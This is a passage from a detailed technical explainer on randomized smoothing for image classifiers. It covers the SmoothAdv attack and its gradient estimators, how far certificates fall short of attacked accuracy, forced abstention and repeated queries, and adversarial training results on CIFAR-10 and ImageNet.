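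*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) uses the same logarithm of a sample mean to train generative models, and proves that each additional draw brings its expected value closer to the limit or leaves it unchanged. The attack's expected objective therefore starts at the averaged loss when $m = 1$ and falls towards the SmoothAdv objective as $m$ increases. The two perturbations from the earlier example show how quickly it falls. Perturbation A fools the smoothed classifier by giving the true class a probability of 0.45 on every draw. Perturbation B fails because it gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on 70% of the draws and 0.001 on the rest.

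| Draws $m$ | Expected objective, perturbation A | Expected objective, perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The ranking becomes correct between two and four draws. The $1/m$ formula predicts an excess of 0.027 for B at $m = 8$, close to the actual 0.031. At $m = 2$ it predicts 0.11, but the actual excess is 0.56, because there is a 9% chance that both draws are bad and the logarithm greatly magnifies the effect of that case.

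Once $m$ is moderately large, random error matters more than bias. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) calls the bias of such a logarithm negligible in practice, because it shrinks like $1/n$ in the number of samples $n$, while the random error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. For perturbation B at $m = 128$, the bias is about 0.002 and the standard deviation is about 0.06.

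There is a further reason why the bias does little harm to this attack. For one set of draws, the plug-in gradient equals $-\nabla\bar F/\bar F$, where $\bar F$ is the sample mean. The numerator is an unbiased estimate of $-\nabla G(x+\delta)_y$, because differentiation and averaging are both linear. The denominator changes only the length of the vector. The bias arises because sets of draws with a small $\bar F$ produce longer gradients and so count for more in the long run. PGD rescales every gradient to a fixed length before stepping, which removes that effect. (Rescaling introduces a distortion of its own, since it gives every set of draws the same influence, but this also fades as $m$ grows.)

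*Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives*, a 2018 paper on training generative models, describes a correction for the bias called the jackknife. It combines the estimate from all the draws with the estimates that leave out one draw each. This reduces the bias but increases the variance, so it seems a poor choice for an attacker whose main problem is random error.

### A gradient without backpropagation

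The attacker can also do without the network's gradient. The logarithm does not affect which perturbation is best, so it is enough to minimise $G(x')_y$, where $x' = x+\delta$. Write $\varphi_\sigma$ for the density of the noise and $t = x' + \varepsilon$ for the noisy image:

$$G(x')_y = \int F(t)_y\,\varphi_\sigma(t-x')\,dt.$$

In this form $x'$ appears only in the Gaussian density, which is smooth however jagged $F$ may be. Differentiating the density with respect to $x'$ multiplies it by $(t-x')/\sigma^2$, which is $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. Hence

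$$\nabla G(x')_y = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\,F(x'+\varepsilon)_y\right].$$

This identity is Stein's lemma. The attacker estimates its right-hand side by averaging $\varepsilon_i F_i/\sigma^2$ over $m$ noise draws. Noise directions in which the network still assigns high probability to the true class get a large coefficient, and the attacker moves the input in the opposite direction.

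Salman and colleagues list several advantages of the estimator. It is unbiased and needs only forward passes, which saves time, and it saves memory because the attacker does not have to store the network's intermediate values for backpropagation. The identity also holds when $F$ is replaced by the votes of $f$, each of them 0 or 1, so an attacker can directly lower the vote share that determines $g$'s prediction and avoid the mismatch between $g$ and $G$.

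The drawback of this estimate is its high variance. Even if $F$ gave the same probability everywhere, so that the true gradient was zero, each noise sample would still contribute a long vector in a random direction, and these vectors cancel only slowly as more samples are averaged.

The noise averages out slowly even in a favourable case. Let $f$ be a linear classifier with its boundary running through $x'$, so that the true class receives half the votes. The slope bound from the proof of the certificate then holds with equality, and the true gradient has length $\phi(0)/\sigma \approx 0.40/\sigma$, the largest possible. A single draw's contribution has a root-mean-square length of $\sqrt{d/2}/\sigma$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, the gradient has length 0.80 and the noise has length 78. Averaging 128 draws cuts the noise to about 6.9, but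 the estimate still points about 83 degrees away from the true gradient. Reducing the noise to the length of the gradient takes about 9,700 draws, or about 470,000 on ImageNet, which has 150,528 coordinates. Subtracting one half from every vote keeps the estimator unbiased, because the noise has mean zero, and halves the number of draws needed, but this is still far from enough.

With backpropagation, the error does not grow with dimension in this way. If a smooth $F$ depends on the image only through its position along one direction, every draw's gradient lies along that direction, and the other 3,071 directions contribute no error. Real networks don't have this simple structure, but the error still depends on how much the gradient of $F$ varies between draws rather than on the length of the noise. Burda and colleagues describe the same contrast in generative models, where two unbiased estimators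 estimate the same gradient and the one that differentiates through the network tends to have lower variance.

### One attack, step by step

The PGD version of SmoothAdv takes an image $x$ with label $y$, an attack radius $\epsilon$, a number of steps $T$ and a number of noise samples $m$.

1. Draw the noise vectors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_m$ and set $\delta = 0$.
2. Run the base classifier on the $m$ images $x+\delta+\varepsilon_i$ and average the probabilities it gives to $y$.
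3. Take minus the logarithm of that average and backpropagate to get its gradient $v$ with respect to $\delta$.
4. Move $\delta$ a distance of $2\epsilon/T$ in the direction of $v$.
5. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$.
6. Repeat from step 2, with the same noise vectors, until $T$ steps are complete.

The step size lets the attack travel up to twice the attack radius in total. With $T = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, each step has length 0.05. An attack that moves in a straight line reaches the edge of the ball after ten steps and can use the remaining ten to move along it. With $T = 2$, the first step reaches the edge.

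The other version of SmoothAdv uses an attack called decoupled direction and norm (DDN). *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced DDN for ordinary networks. DDN searches for the closest image that the model misclassifies, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss inside a fixed ball. DDN's problem is harder because no simple projection can enforce misclassification. Earlier attacks added a penalty term to balance distance against misclassification, but Rony and colleagues found that the best weight for this term ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ between MNIST images.

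DDN avoids the penalty by controlling the length of the perturbation separately. At each step it moves the perturbation along the normalised gradient, then rescales it to a target length. The target length is multiplied by $1-\gamma$ if the current image fools the model and by $1+\gamma$ otherwise. The attack ends up crossing the decision boundary repeatedly, and it returns the shortest successful perturbation it found. SmoothAdv uses the same procedure but takes the gradient from the plug-in estimator.

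Salman and colleagues kept the original settings, with a starting length of 1 and $\gamma = 0.05$, but ran only 2 to 10 steps, whereas Rony and colleagues had described about 100 as a small number. Before any cap from the attack radius, the target length can only reach values between 0.90 and 1.10 in two steps, and between 0.60 and 1.63 in ten. Such short runs cannot find the nearest adversarial example if it lies much closer than the lower limit, but Salman and colleagues still report good results from using them in training.

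### Reusing the noise

Salman and colleagues use the same noise vectors for all $T$ steps, and say only that, intuitively, this stabilises the attack. Fixing the noise makes the sampled objective a deterministic function of $\delta$, so each step continues to increase the same function. If the noise were redrawn at every step, the function would change each time, and part of each step would undo the previous one.

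An attack that reuses a fixed set of draws can overfit to them, lowering the average probability on those $m$ noisy copies without lowering $G$ by nearly as much. Suppose an attacker compares perturbation A with a useless perturbation B on a fixed set of draws. With one draw, B looks better 30% of the time. With 16 draws this happens 2.6% of the time, and with 128 almost never. Drawing fresh noise at each step also avoids the problem, because over 20 steps the attacker uses 20 times as many noise vectors.

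Attacks differ in whether they reuse noise or draw new noise at each gradient step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes expectation over transformation as sampling at each gradient step. The software library Torchattacks adapts the SmoothAdv code to perturbations bounded at each pixel and draws new noise at every step, using five vectors by default. Salman and colleagues do not report comparing reused and new noise, so their choice rests on intuition.

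### How many draws the attack needs

To measure the effect of $m$, Salman and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 models that Cohen and colleagues had trained with Gaussian augmentation. They ran 20 steps of the PGD version with $m$ set to 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128, then classified the resulting images with PREDICT, counting an abstention as an error. At each radius they recorded the highest accuracy under attack among the models with $\sigma$ of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so lower values indicate a stronger attack.

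With one noise sample, SmoothAdv was a weaker attack than plain PGD on the base classifier, even though plain PGD ignores the noise. The $m = 1$ identity explains why SmoothAdv's better objective did not help, but not why the attack did worse. A likely reason is that a single noisy copy lies far from the image in an arbitrary direction, so a perturbation fitted to it may not work on other copies, whereas plain PGD uses the clean image, which is at the centre of the noise.

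Using more noise samples made the attack steadily stronger and narrowed the gap between attacked and certified accuracy, but Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 samples. By then, noise in the gradient was no longer the main limit on this attack, though PGD might still have missed better perturbations for other reasons.

They also tried the gradient-free estimator with various numbers of draws and found the attack quite weak. They suspected that the estimator's high variance was the cause. The calculation above supports this, since at 128 draws the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient even in the favourable case. They left open whether a better version of the estimator could work.

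The table gives the number of times a 20-step attack on a single image runs the network forwards and backwards.

| Attack | Draws per step | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the base classifier | none | 20 | 20 |
| Plug-in estimator | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Plug-in estimator | 8 | 160 | 160 |
| Plug-in estimator | 128 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Gradient-free estimator | 128 | 2,560 | 0 |
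| Gradient-free estimator, noise as long as the gradient | 9,700 | 194,000 | 0 |

Leaving out the backward pass saves about half the arithmetic, because a backward pass that computes only the image's gradient takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass. With the same compute, the gradient-free attack can use about twice as many noise samples, but it needs 76 times as many in the favourable case.

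Burda and colleagues suggest a compromise for their own models that also works for the plug-in estimator. It runs all $m$ forward passes, picks one draw $i$ with probability $w_i$, and backpropagates through that draw alone. This gives the plug-in gradient on average, and with $m = 128$ a 20-step attack needs 2,560 forward passes but only 20 backward passes. But each step follows the gradient of a single noisy copy, which brings back much of the random error that the extra draws were meant to remove.

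Using 128 draws adds relatively little computation to evaluation, since PREDICT with its usual 100,000 samples needs about 39 times as many forward passes as the attack. Training has to repeat the attack for every image in every pass through the data, and Salman and colleagues used at most eight draws for it.

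## What a failed attack shows about a smoothed classifier

The true robust accuracy of a smoothed classifier at radius $r$ is the share of test images that $g$ classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every perturbation of length up to $r$. Nobody can compute this number for a neural network, because it depends on infinitely many perturbations. Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy bound it from either side:

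$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

A failed attack on an image with no certificate at radius $r$ leaves open whether some other perturbation within $r$ would succeed. True robust accuracy at $r$ is the share of images that are classified correctly under every perturbation within that radius. It includes every correctly classified image whose certified radius is at least $r$ and excludes any image for which an attack has found a successful perturbation within $r$. If certified accuracy is 40% and accuracy under attack is 55%, true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between them, because 15% of the images survived the attack but have no certificate at $r$.

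The certified and attack results may differ because the certified radius is much smaller than the distance at which $g$ first changes its answer, or because the attack misses a perturbation that would change it. Sampling can also shift both results, since CERTIFY and PREDICT estimate $g$ from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. We cannot tell from the size of the gap how much each cause contributes.

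The two bounds can still settle some comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues found that the certified accuracy of their best models was higher than the attacked accuracy of the best models trained with Gaussian augmentation. A stronger attack could only lower the attacked accuracy of the Gaussian-trained models, so it could not reverse this ranking, though it could reverse one based on attacked accuracy for both sets of models.

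### How far a certificate can fall short

At a given noise level, the certificate depends only on the vote shares at $x$, so two classifiers with the same shares get the same radius, even if one changes its prediction just outside that radius and the other never does. Cohen and colleagues give an example of each.

Suppose the base classifier is linear and chooses between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Only the part of the noise that lies along $w$ affects the vote, and $w \cdot \varepsilon$ is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. The vote share is therefore

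$$p_A = \Phi\left(\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sigma\|w\|}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

For a linear classifier, the certified radius $R$ is exactly the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier's predictions, so a perturbation slightly longer than $R$, aimed straight at the boundary, changes the prediction of the smoothed classifier $g$. If an attack fails at $1.01R$, a better attack would have succeeded.

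The opposite example needs only one input coordinate and $\sigma = 1$. Let $f$ return class B between $-t$ and $t$ and class A everywhere else, with $t = 0.613$. At $x = 0$, $f$ assigns 54.0% of the noisy copies to class A, which gives a certified radius of 0.1. Moving the input by 0.1 raises that share to 54.2%, because any move away from zero shifts the noise away from the interval where $f$ returns B. The certificate assumes a worst case in which the share falls to 50% at that distance. The share is 70% at a distance of 1 and 92% at 2. The smoothed classifier returns A for every input, so no attack can succeed at any distance, yet other choices of $t$ make the certified radius arbitrarily small.

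CERTIFY also abstains on some images, and these count as uncertified at every radius even if $g$ classifies them correctly and stably. Salman and colleagues report that the Gaussian-augmentation model with the best CIFAR-10 results at radii of 1.0 and above abstained on 29.5% of test images. Their own best models for those radii abstained on 4% to 13%.

### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet model with $\sigma = 0.25$ to see how loose the certificate is for a real network. For each correctly classified image with certified radius $R$, they searched for an adversarial example within $1.5R$ and then within $2R$. Their PGD attack on the averaged loss, with 20 steps of length 0.1, succeeded on 17% of the images at $1.5R$ and on 53% at $2R$.

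For the 53%, the nearest adversarial example lies between $R$ and $2R$, so even a perfect certificate could not have doubled the radius. The other 47% are harder to interpret, partly because the averaged loss can favour perturbations that leave the vote unchanged. The attack's range was also limited. Its twenty steps cover at most 2.0, and the largest possible $2R$ at this noise level with 100,000 samples is about 1.96. For the images with the largest certificates, the attack could therefore reach the edge of the ball only by moving in an almost straight line. A stronger attack might have raised both success rates.

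In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used certificates to search for the smallest successful perturbation instead of testing a fixed radius. Until the label changes, the certificate at the current point gives a ball that contains no adversarial example, so the attack steps outside it. Once the label changes, the certificate at the new point gives a radius within which the wrong label holds. The attacker can move almost that far back towards the original image without losing the misclassification, and can repeat this to shrink the perturbation further.

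Cullen and colleagues compared this attack with existing ones on smoothed ResNet-18 networks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma = 0.5$. The last column shows how far the perturbations exceeded the certified radius. That column and the median cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Median perturbation | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification-aware attack | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
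| PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 3.13 | 432% |
| AutoAttack | 94% | 4.00 | 493% |
| DeepFool | 88% | 2.44 | 504% |

For the images on which the certification-aware attack succeeded, the nearest adversarial examples were typically no more than about 1.6 times as far away as the certificates guarantee. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, might on its own have suggested a ratio of about six. The networks and certificates were the same, so most of the gap between AutoAttack's estimate and the guaranteed distance came from AutoAttack missing closer examples. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoAttack and DeepFool, because Cullen and colleagues tuned the settings of only the first three attacks in the table.

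The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the typical excess at $\sigma = 0.5$ was 127% for the new attack and 211% for PGD. But the new attack succeeded on only 63% of the images and PGD on 82%, so the two figures cover different sets, and the new attack may have fooled mainly the easier images. When the noise level rose to 1.0, the new attack's excess grew from 127% to 157% on ImageNet and from 82% to 90% on MNIST, but stayed at 56% on CIFAR-10. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the bound becomes looser as the noise grows. The attack's success rate on ImageNet also fell to 52%, so a weaker attack may explain part of the increase in excess there.

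They counted an attack as successful only if the altered image had a non-zero certificate for its wrong label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the size of that certificate to measure an attack's strength. A stricter requirement like this widens the measured gap by itself. If the original image has certified radius $R$ and the altered one has certified radius $R_{\text{adv}}$, the two balls carry different labels and cannot overlap, so the images must lie at least $R + R_{\text{adv}}$ apart, however good the attack is.

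None of these attacks breaks a certificate, since they all succeed outside the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues still recommend that operators keep certificates secret. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, because an attacker can recompute it from the vote shares and the noise level, so they advise releasing only the predicted class. They expect this to make an attack harder and require more resources, but an attacker could still train a substitute model.

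### Forced abstention and the number of prediction samples

The certificate applies to $g$, but a user receives the output of PREDICT, which may abstain. Salman and colleagues counted abstentions as errors. When they increased the number of noisy copies PREDICT used and kept the attack at 128 noise draws, accuracy under attack rose because PREDICT abstained less often.

Attacked accuracy measured this way is not strictly an upper bound on the robust accuracy of $g$, because PREDICT can abstain on an image that $g$ still classifies correctly. With few noisy copies, attacked accuracy could even fall below certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues used 100,000 copies by default, which makes the effect small.

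An attacker can also cause abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly shorter than $R$ might leave the correct class with just over half of the votes. The prediction of $g$ stays the same, as the certificate guarantees, but the votes split almost evenly, so PREDICT often abstains. Where abstaining does harm, the attack has succeeded inside the certified radius.

The number of noisy copies determines how much of the certified ball this can affect. The table assumes two classes and a failure rate of 0.001. Its second column gives the share of votes the leading class needs before PREDICT returns an answer.

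| Noisy copies | Votes needed | Reduction in radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | $0.44\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | $0.13\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | $0.04\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | $0.01\sigma$ |

The last column follows from the Lipschitz property behind the certificate. The vote share of the correct class stays above $q$ within a distance of $R - \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$, so PREDICT answers at least about half the time inside that smaller ball. Cohen and colleagues suggest a certificate of this kind, which requires a margin between the classes, for anyone concerned about an attacker forcing abstentions.

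With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, an image with $p_A = 0.9$ has a certified radius of 0.64. If the base classifier is linear, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the correct class's vote share to 61%. PREDICT then abstains 87% of the time with 100 noisy copies, but almost always returns the correct class with 10,000.

Using few copies looks much less risky on unattacked images. In the ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, increasing the copies from 100 to 10,000 removed most of the abstentions but raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%, because PREDICT had abstained mainly on images that $g$ gets wrong. Each prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000, so a user who tested only clean images would have good reason to choose 100.

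### Repeated attempts and fixed noise

PREDICT normally draws new noise for each query, so the same image can get different answers. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) studies an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one misclassification. If the classifier is right with probability $p$ on each query, it is right on all $N$ queries with probability $p^N$.

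Suppose the base classifier labels 60% of an image's noisy copies correctly. A plain majority vote over 100 copies is then wrong in about 1.7% of queries, so an attacker who submits the image 100 times has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. PREDICT's abstention rule limits the chance of a wrong label to at most 0.1% per query, but that still allows up to a 63% chance of at least one wrong label over 1,000 queries.

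Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by running a base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and dividing the results into separate votes. For comparison, they fixed the random seed so that every query used the same noise. Repeated queries did not change the fixed version's accuracy, but the random version's accuracy fell below it as the attacker made more attempts, even with 100 copies per vote.

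Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against both versions, this time with full access to the network. With about five or more noisy copies, the two versions had the same accuracy under attack. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining the network's answers at several points near the original image, and that unpredictable noise adds nothing. But they implemented PGD as Cohen and colleagues had described it, with the averaged loss as its objective, and this attack may be weak. The matching accuracies are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they do not establish how robust either version is.

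Fixing the seed also creates a problem, because the certificate applies to $g$, which averages over all possible noise, and a vote over five known noise vectors is a different classifier. An attacker who knows those vectors can fit the perturbation to them.

### Settings that certify well and settings that hinder attacks

The attacks above use gradients or vote shares. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) considered a black-box attacker, who sees only the predicted label. They ran three such attacks, RayS, SurFree and HSJA, on 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries each. One base classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50. Smoothing it with a noise level of 0.05 or 0.15 lowered its clean accuracy by 3 or 12 percentage points, respectively. The other was a network trained on noisy images and smoothed at 0.25, which also lost about 12 points.

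The perturbations these attacks found were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. The model trained on noise had larger certificates than the ordinary network smoothed at 0.15 but was no harder to attack. Against RayS, it was less robust than the ordinary network without smoothing. Using fewer noisy copies per prediction made the smoothed models harder to attack, although a large certificate needs many copies. Maho and colleagues conclude that the settings that produce large certificates often conflict with those that defend best in practice.

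They attribute the benefit of few copies to the binary search that all three attacks use to find a point on the decision boundary. Near the boundary, a vote over few copies gives random answers, so the search often ends in the wrong place. HSJA was affected most because it estimates the boundary's direction from that point. RayS depends less on the search and was less affected.

Maho and colleagues also argue that the usual definition of an adversarial example does not fit a classifier with random answers. They propose counting an altered image as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong with at least a chosen probability. Raising that probability to 80% made the attacks' perturbations only slightly longer. This fits the theory, which predicts an increase of only about $0.1\sigma$ in the smallest possible perturbation for a majority vote over 100 copies.

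The factor of 30 probably reflects the difficulty of attacking through labels alone more than looseness in the certificate. With gradients, Cohen and colleagues fooled the classifier on more than half of their certified ImageNet images within twice the certified radius, although they used a different noise level. Small votes help only against an attacker who doesn't adapt. An attacker with a larger query budget could submit each point several times and take the majority answer, which would make the binary search work again. Small votes also make it easier to get a wrong label by chance when an attacker resubmits one image.

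## Training the base classifier on attacks against its smoothed version

SmoothAdv alters each training image to fool the current smoothed classifier, adds Gaussian noise, and trains the base classifier on the result. Salman and colleagues added the attack to Gaussian augmentation and changed as little else as possible. With an attack radius of zero and one noise draw per image, the method is identical to Gaussian augmentation.

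### One minibatch

Take a minibatch of $B$ labelled images. The weights stay fixed while the attack runs and change only in the last step.

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors for each image.
2. Run $T$ steps of PGD or DDN on each image, with the plug-in gradient computed from that image's $m$ noise vectors at every step.
3. Add each of the same $m$ vectors to the finished adversarial image. This produces $mB$ noisy images, which keep their original labels.
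4. Take one gradient step on the weights to lower the ordinary cross-entropy loss on these $mB$ images.

With the CIFAR-10 batch size of 256 and $m = 8$, each weight update uses 2,048 noisy images.

The attack raises the SmoothAdv objective, while the weight update lowers the averaged loss, which is an upper bound on it.

Reusing the noise in the third step matters most when $m$ is small. A perturbation fitted to one or two noisy copies may have little effect on copies with different noise. Reusing the noise means the network trains on the same copies that the attack made harder to classify.

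### Settings and cost

Salman and colleagues kept the architectures, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules of Cohen and colleagues so that the results would be directly comparable, and changed the number of epochs only for CIFAR-10. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.)

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | ResNet-110 | ResNet-50 |
| Noise draws $m$ | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 |
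| Attack steps $T$ | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 (PGD), 2 (DDN) |
| Attack radius $\epsilon$ | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 |
| Noise level $\sigma$ | 0.12, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Epochs | 150 | 90 |
| Batch size | 256 | 400 |
| Graphics cards | one NVIDIA P100 | four NVIDIA V100s |

The attack radius is zero in the first epoch, rises linearly over the first ten, and then stays constant. The network's first layer standardises the pixel values after the noise and the attack are applied, so $\epsilon$, $\sigma$ and the certified radius all refer to the original pixel scale.

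Each attack step runs the network forwards and backwards on $m$ noisy copies of the image, and the weight update does so once more. One training image therefore takes $m(T+1)$ forward-backward passes per epoch, compared with one for Gaussian augmentation. The CIFAR-10 setting with the fewest passes, $T = 2$ and $m = 1$, takes 3, while $T = 10$ and $m = 8$ takes 88. The ratio of total computation is somewhat lower than the ratio of passes, because the attack's backward passes do not compute gradients for the weights.

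Training a CIFAR-10 model took a few hours to a few days, depending on $T$ and $m$. Training on ImageNet took two to six days, depending on whether the run used SmoothAdv or only Gaussian noise. This range is roughly consistent with the number of passes, since two-step DDN with one noise draw takes three passes per image.

### How a heuristic can enlarge a proved radius

Adversarial training gives no guarantee by itself, but the radii certified afterwards are proved because the certificate holds for any base classifier. CERTIFY draws fresh noise after training, so its failure rate does not depend on the training either. Training on attacks against $G$ increases the radii if it makes $f$ classify more noisy copies of the test images correctly. Only this improvement on test images needs to be shown by experiment. If it does not occur, the user gets small radii or wrong labels, but no more false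 certificates than before. Three of the PGD runs that Salman and colleagues list failed, scoring 9% or 10% at every radius their noise level allows. A classifier that returned the same class for every image would score about the same, because noise would never change its prediction and it would be right one time in ten.

*Augment then Smooth* (2023) summarises the motivation for SmoothAdv as a need for classifiers that better resist local perturbations, which adversarial training is the best known way to produce. This does not fully explain how SmoothAdv improves the certificate at $x$, which depends only on the votes at $x$, not on how $g$ behaves nearby. If $G$ gives the true class at least probability $q$ everywhere in the attacker's ball, it also does so at $x$, but the probability there may be no higher than $q$. The training has to raise the votes at $x$ well above their worst value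 nearby, and whether it does so depends on where it makes the network robust.

### Robustness at the clean image is not enough

Ordinary adversarial training optimizes $f$ to keep the same prediction within a small distance of the clean image. This would be enough for a linear classifier, because its certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

A deep network need not behave this way. A noisy CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.5$ is at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 28 from the original, and the chance that one lands within distance 1 is below $10^{-3000}$. So $f$ could return the right class everywhere within distance 1, and have excellent accuracy under attacks of that size, while $g$ is still wrong because $f$ misclassifies nearly every noisy copy.

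Salman and colleagues report that plain adversarial training gives good accuracy under attack but noticeably worse certificates than SmoothAdv. Two later papers similarly stress the importance of training for smoothing. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) says the certificate is weak unless training is designed for smoothing. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) criticises most earlier training procedures for not fully considering the accuracy and robustness of the smoothed classifier.

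### The comparison with plain adversarial training

Salman and colleagues compared three ways of using PGD in training on CIFAR-10:

- attack the base classifier at the clean image, and train on the adversarial image;
- attack the base classifier at the clean image, add Gaussian noise to the adversarial image, and train on the result;
- SmoothAdv, which attacks with the noise already added.

All three methods used two attack steps, and SmoothAdv used a single noise draw. The researchers varied $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ over the same four values each and kept the best certified accuracy at every radius. They plot the results as curves without giving numerical values, and report that SmoothAdv did noticeably better than plain adversarial training at all radii.

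The version with noise added afterwards is the more informative control because, like SmoothAdv, it trains on noisy adversarial images and takes three passes per image. So neither noise in training nor the amount of computation explains SmoothAdv's advantage.

Salman and colleagues attribute the advantage to a match between SmoothAdv's training objective and what the certificate measures. With one noise draw ($m = 1$), however, the SmoothAdv objective and the averaged loss have the same sampled gradient, so the order of the logarithm and the average cannot explain the advantage. Every SmoothAdv model on ImageNet used $m = 1$, so this order played no part in the ImageNet gains, although it makes a large difference when attacking a finished model.

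### What can explain the gain with a single noise draw

With $m = 1$, the attack starts from the noisy image $x + \varepsilon_1$ and searches for a small $\delta$ that raises the base classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on $x + \varepsilon_1 + \delta$. This is ordinary adversarial training with noisy images in place of clean ones. The control computes $\delta$ at $x$ and adds $\varepsilon_1$ afterwards, so it differs only in where the attack computes its gradient.

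That difference probably explains the result, but this is an inference from the algorithm that Salman and colleagues did not test. The gradient at the clean image may point in a very different direction from the gradient 28 units away. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of length 0.5 in a random direction typically moves only about 0.009 along any given gradient. If the two gradients point in largely unrelated directions, the control's perturbation is almost harmless once the noise is added, and the training is close to Gaussian augmentation.

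Robustness at the noisy points also has a direct link to the certificate, which robustness at the clean point lacks. Let $s$ be the share of noisy copies around which $f$ returns the true class everywhere within distance $\epsilon$. Every point within $\epsilon$ of such a copy then also receives the true class. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if one extends a region by $\epsilon$ in all directions, its Gaussian probability grows at least as much as that of a half-space with the same starting probability. Hence

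$$p_A \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \ge \epsilon + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(s).$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and $f$ resists every perturbation up to 0.5 on a fraction $s = 60\%$ of the noisy copies. Then $f$ must classify at least 89% of all noisy copies correctly, and the certified radius is at least 0.63. Knowing only that $f$ classifies 60% of the copies correctly would give a radius of 0.13. Nobody can compute $s$ for a real network, because that would require a perfect attack on every copy, but CERTIFY doesn't need $s$ because it estimates $p_A$ directly.

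This also helps explain why SmoothAdv with one noise draw is better for training than plain PGD on the base classifier, even though it is a weaker test of a finished model. To fool $g$, a perturbation must work on most noisy copies of the input, including ones the attack never used, but during training it only has to work on the single copy that the network is about to learn from.

### Reading the individual runs

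The remaining comparisons use the certified accuracies that Salman and colleagues list for individual models, which call for two cautions.

In the CIFAR-10 tables that vary $T$ with $m = 1$, the labels PGD and DDN appear to be swapped, because the tables that vary $m$ contain identical rows under the opposite names. The lengths of the perturbations show which labelling is right. Two steps of DDN cannot produce a perturbation longer than about 1.10, so raising $\epsilon$ from 1 to 2 should hardly affect its results. At $\sigma = 0.12$, this change lowers clean accuracy from 71% to 54% in one set of rows and raises it from 75% to 78% in the other, so the set with the large drop must be PGD. The ImageNet results show the same pattern with the correct labels.

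Results also vary randomly between runs. For two-step DDN on ImageNet, attack radii of 2 and 4 are equivalent once the gradual rise of $\epsilon$ is over, because neither limit is ever reached, but the paired results still differ by up to two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, results for the nearly equivalent settings $\epsilon = 1$ and $\epsilon = 2$ differ by up to five points. Only consistent trends, or gaps of more than two or three points between single rows, therefore deserve weight.

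### More noise draws

Salman and colleagues found that models trained with a higher $m$ tend to have higher certified accuracy. The table shows this for PGD with $T = 2$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 1$.

| Training | Passes per image | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| SmoothAdv, $m = 1$ | 3 | 64% | 59% | 53% | 45% |
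| SmoothAdv, $m = 2$ | 6 | 68% | 61% | 55% | 46% |
| SmoothAdv, $m = 4$ | 12 | 72% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| SmoothAdv, $m = 8$ | 24 | 73% | 65% | 56% | 46% |

(The figures for Gaussian augmentation here and below differ by up to two points from those that Cohen and colleagues published for the same settings.)

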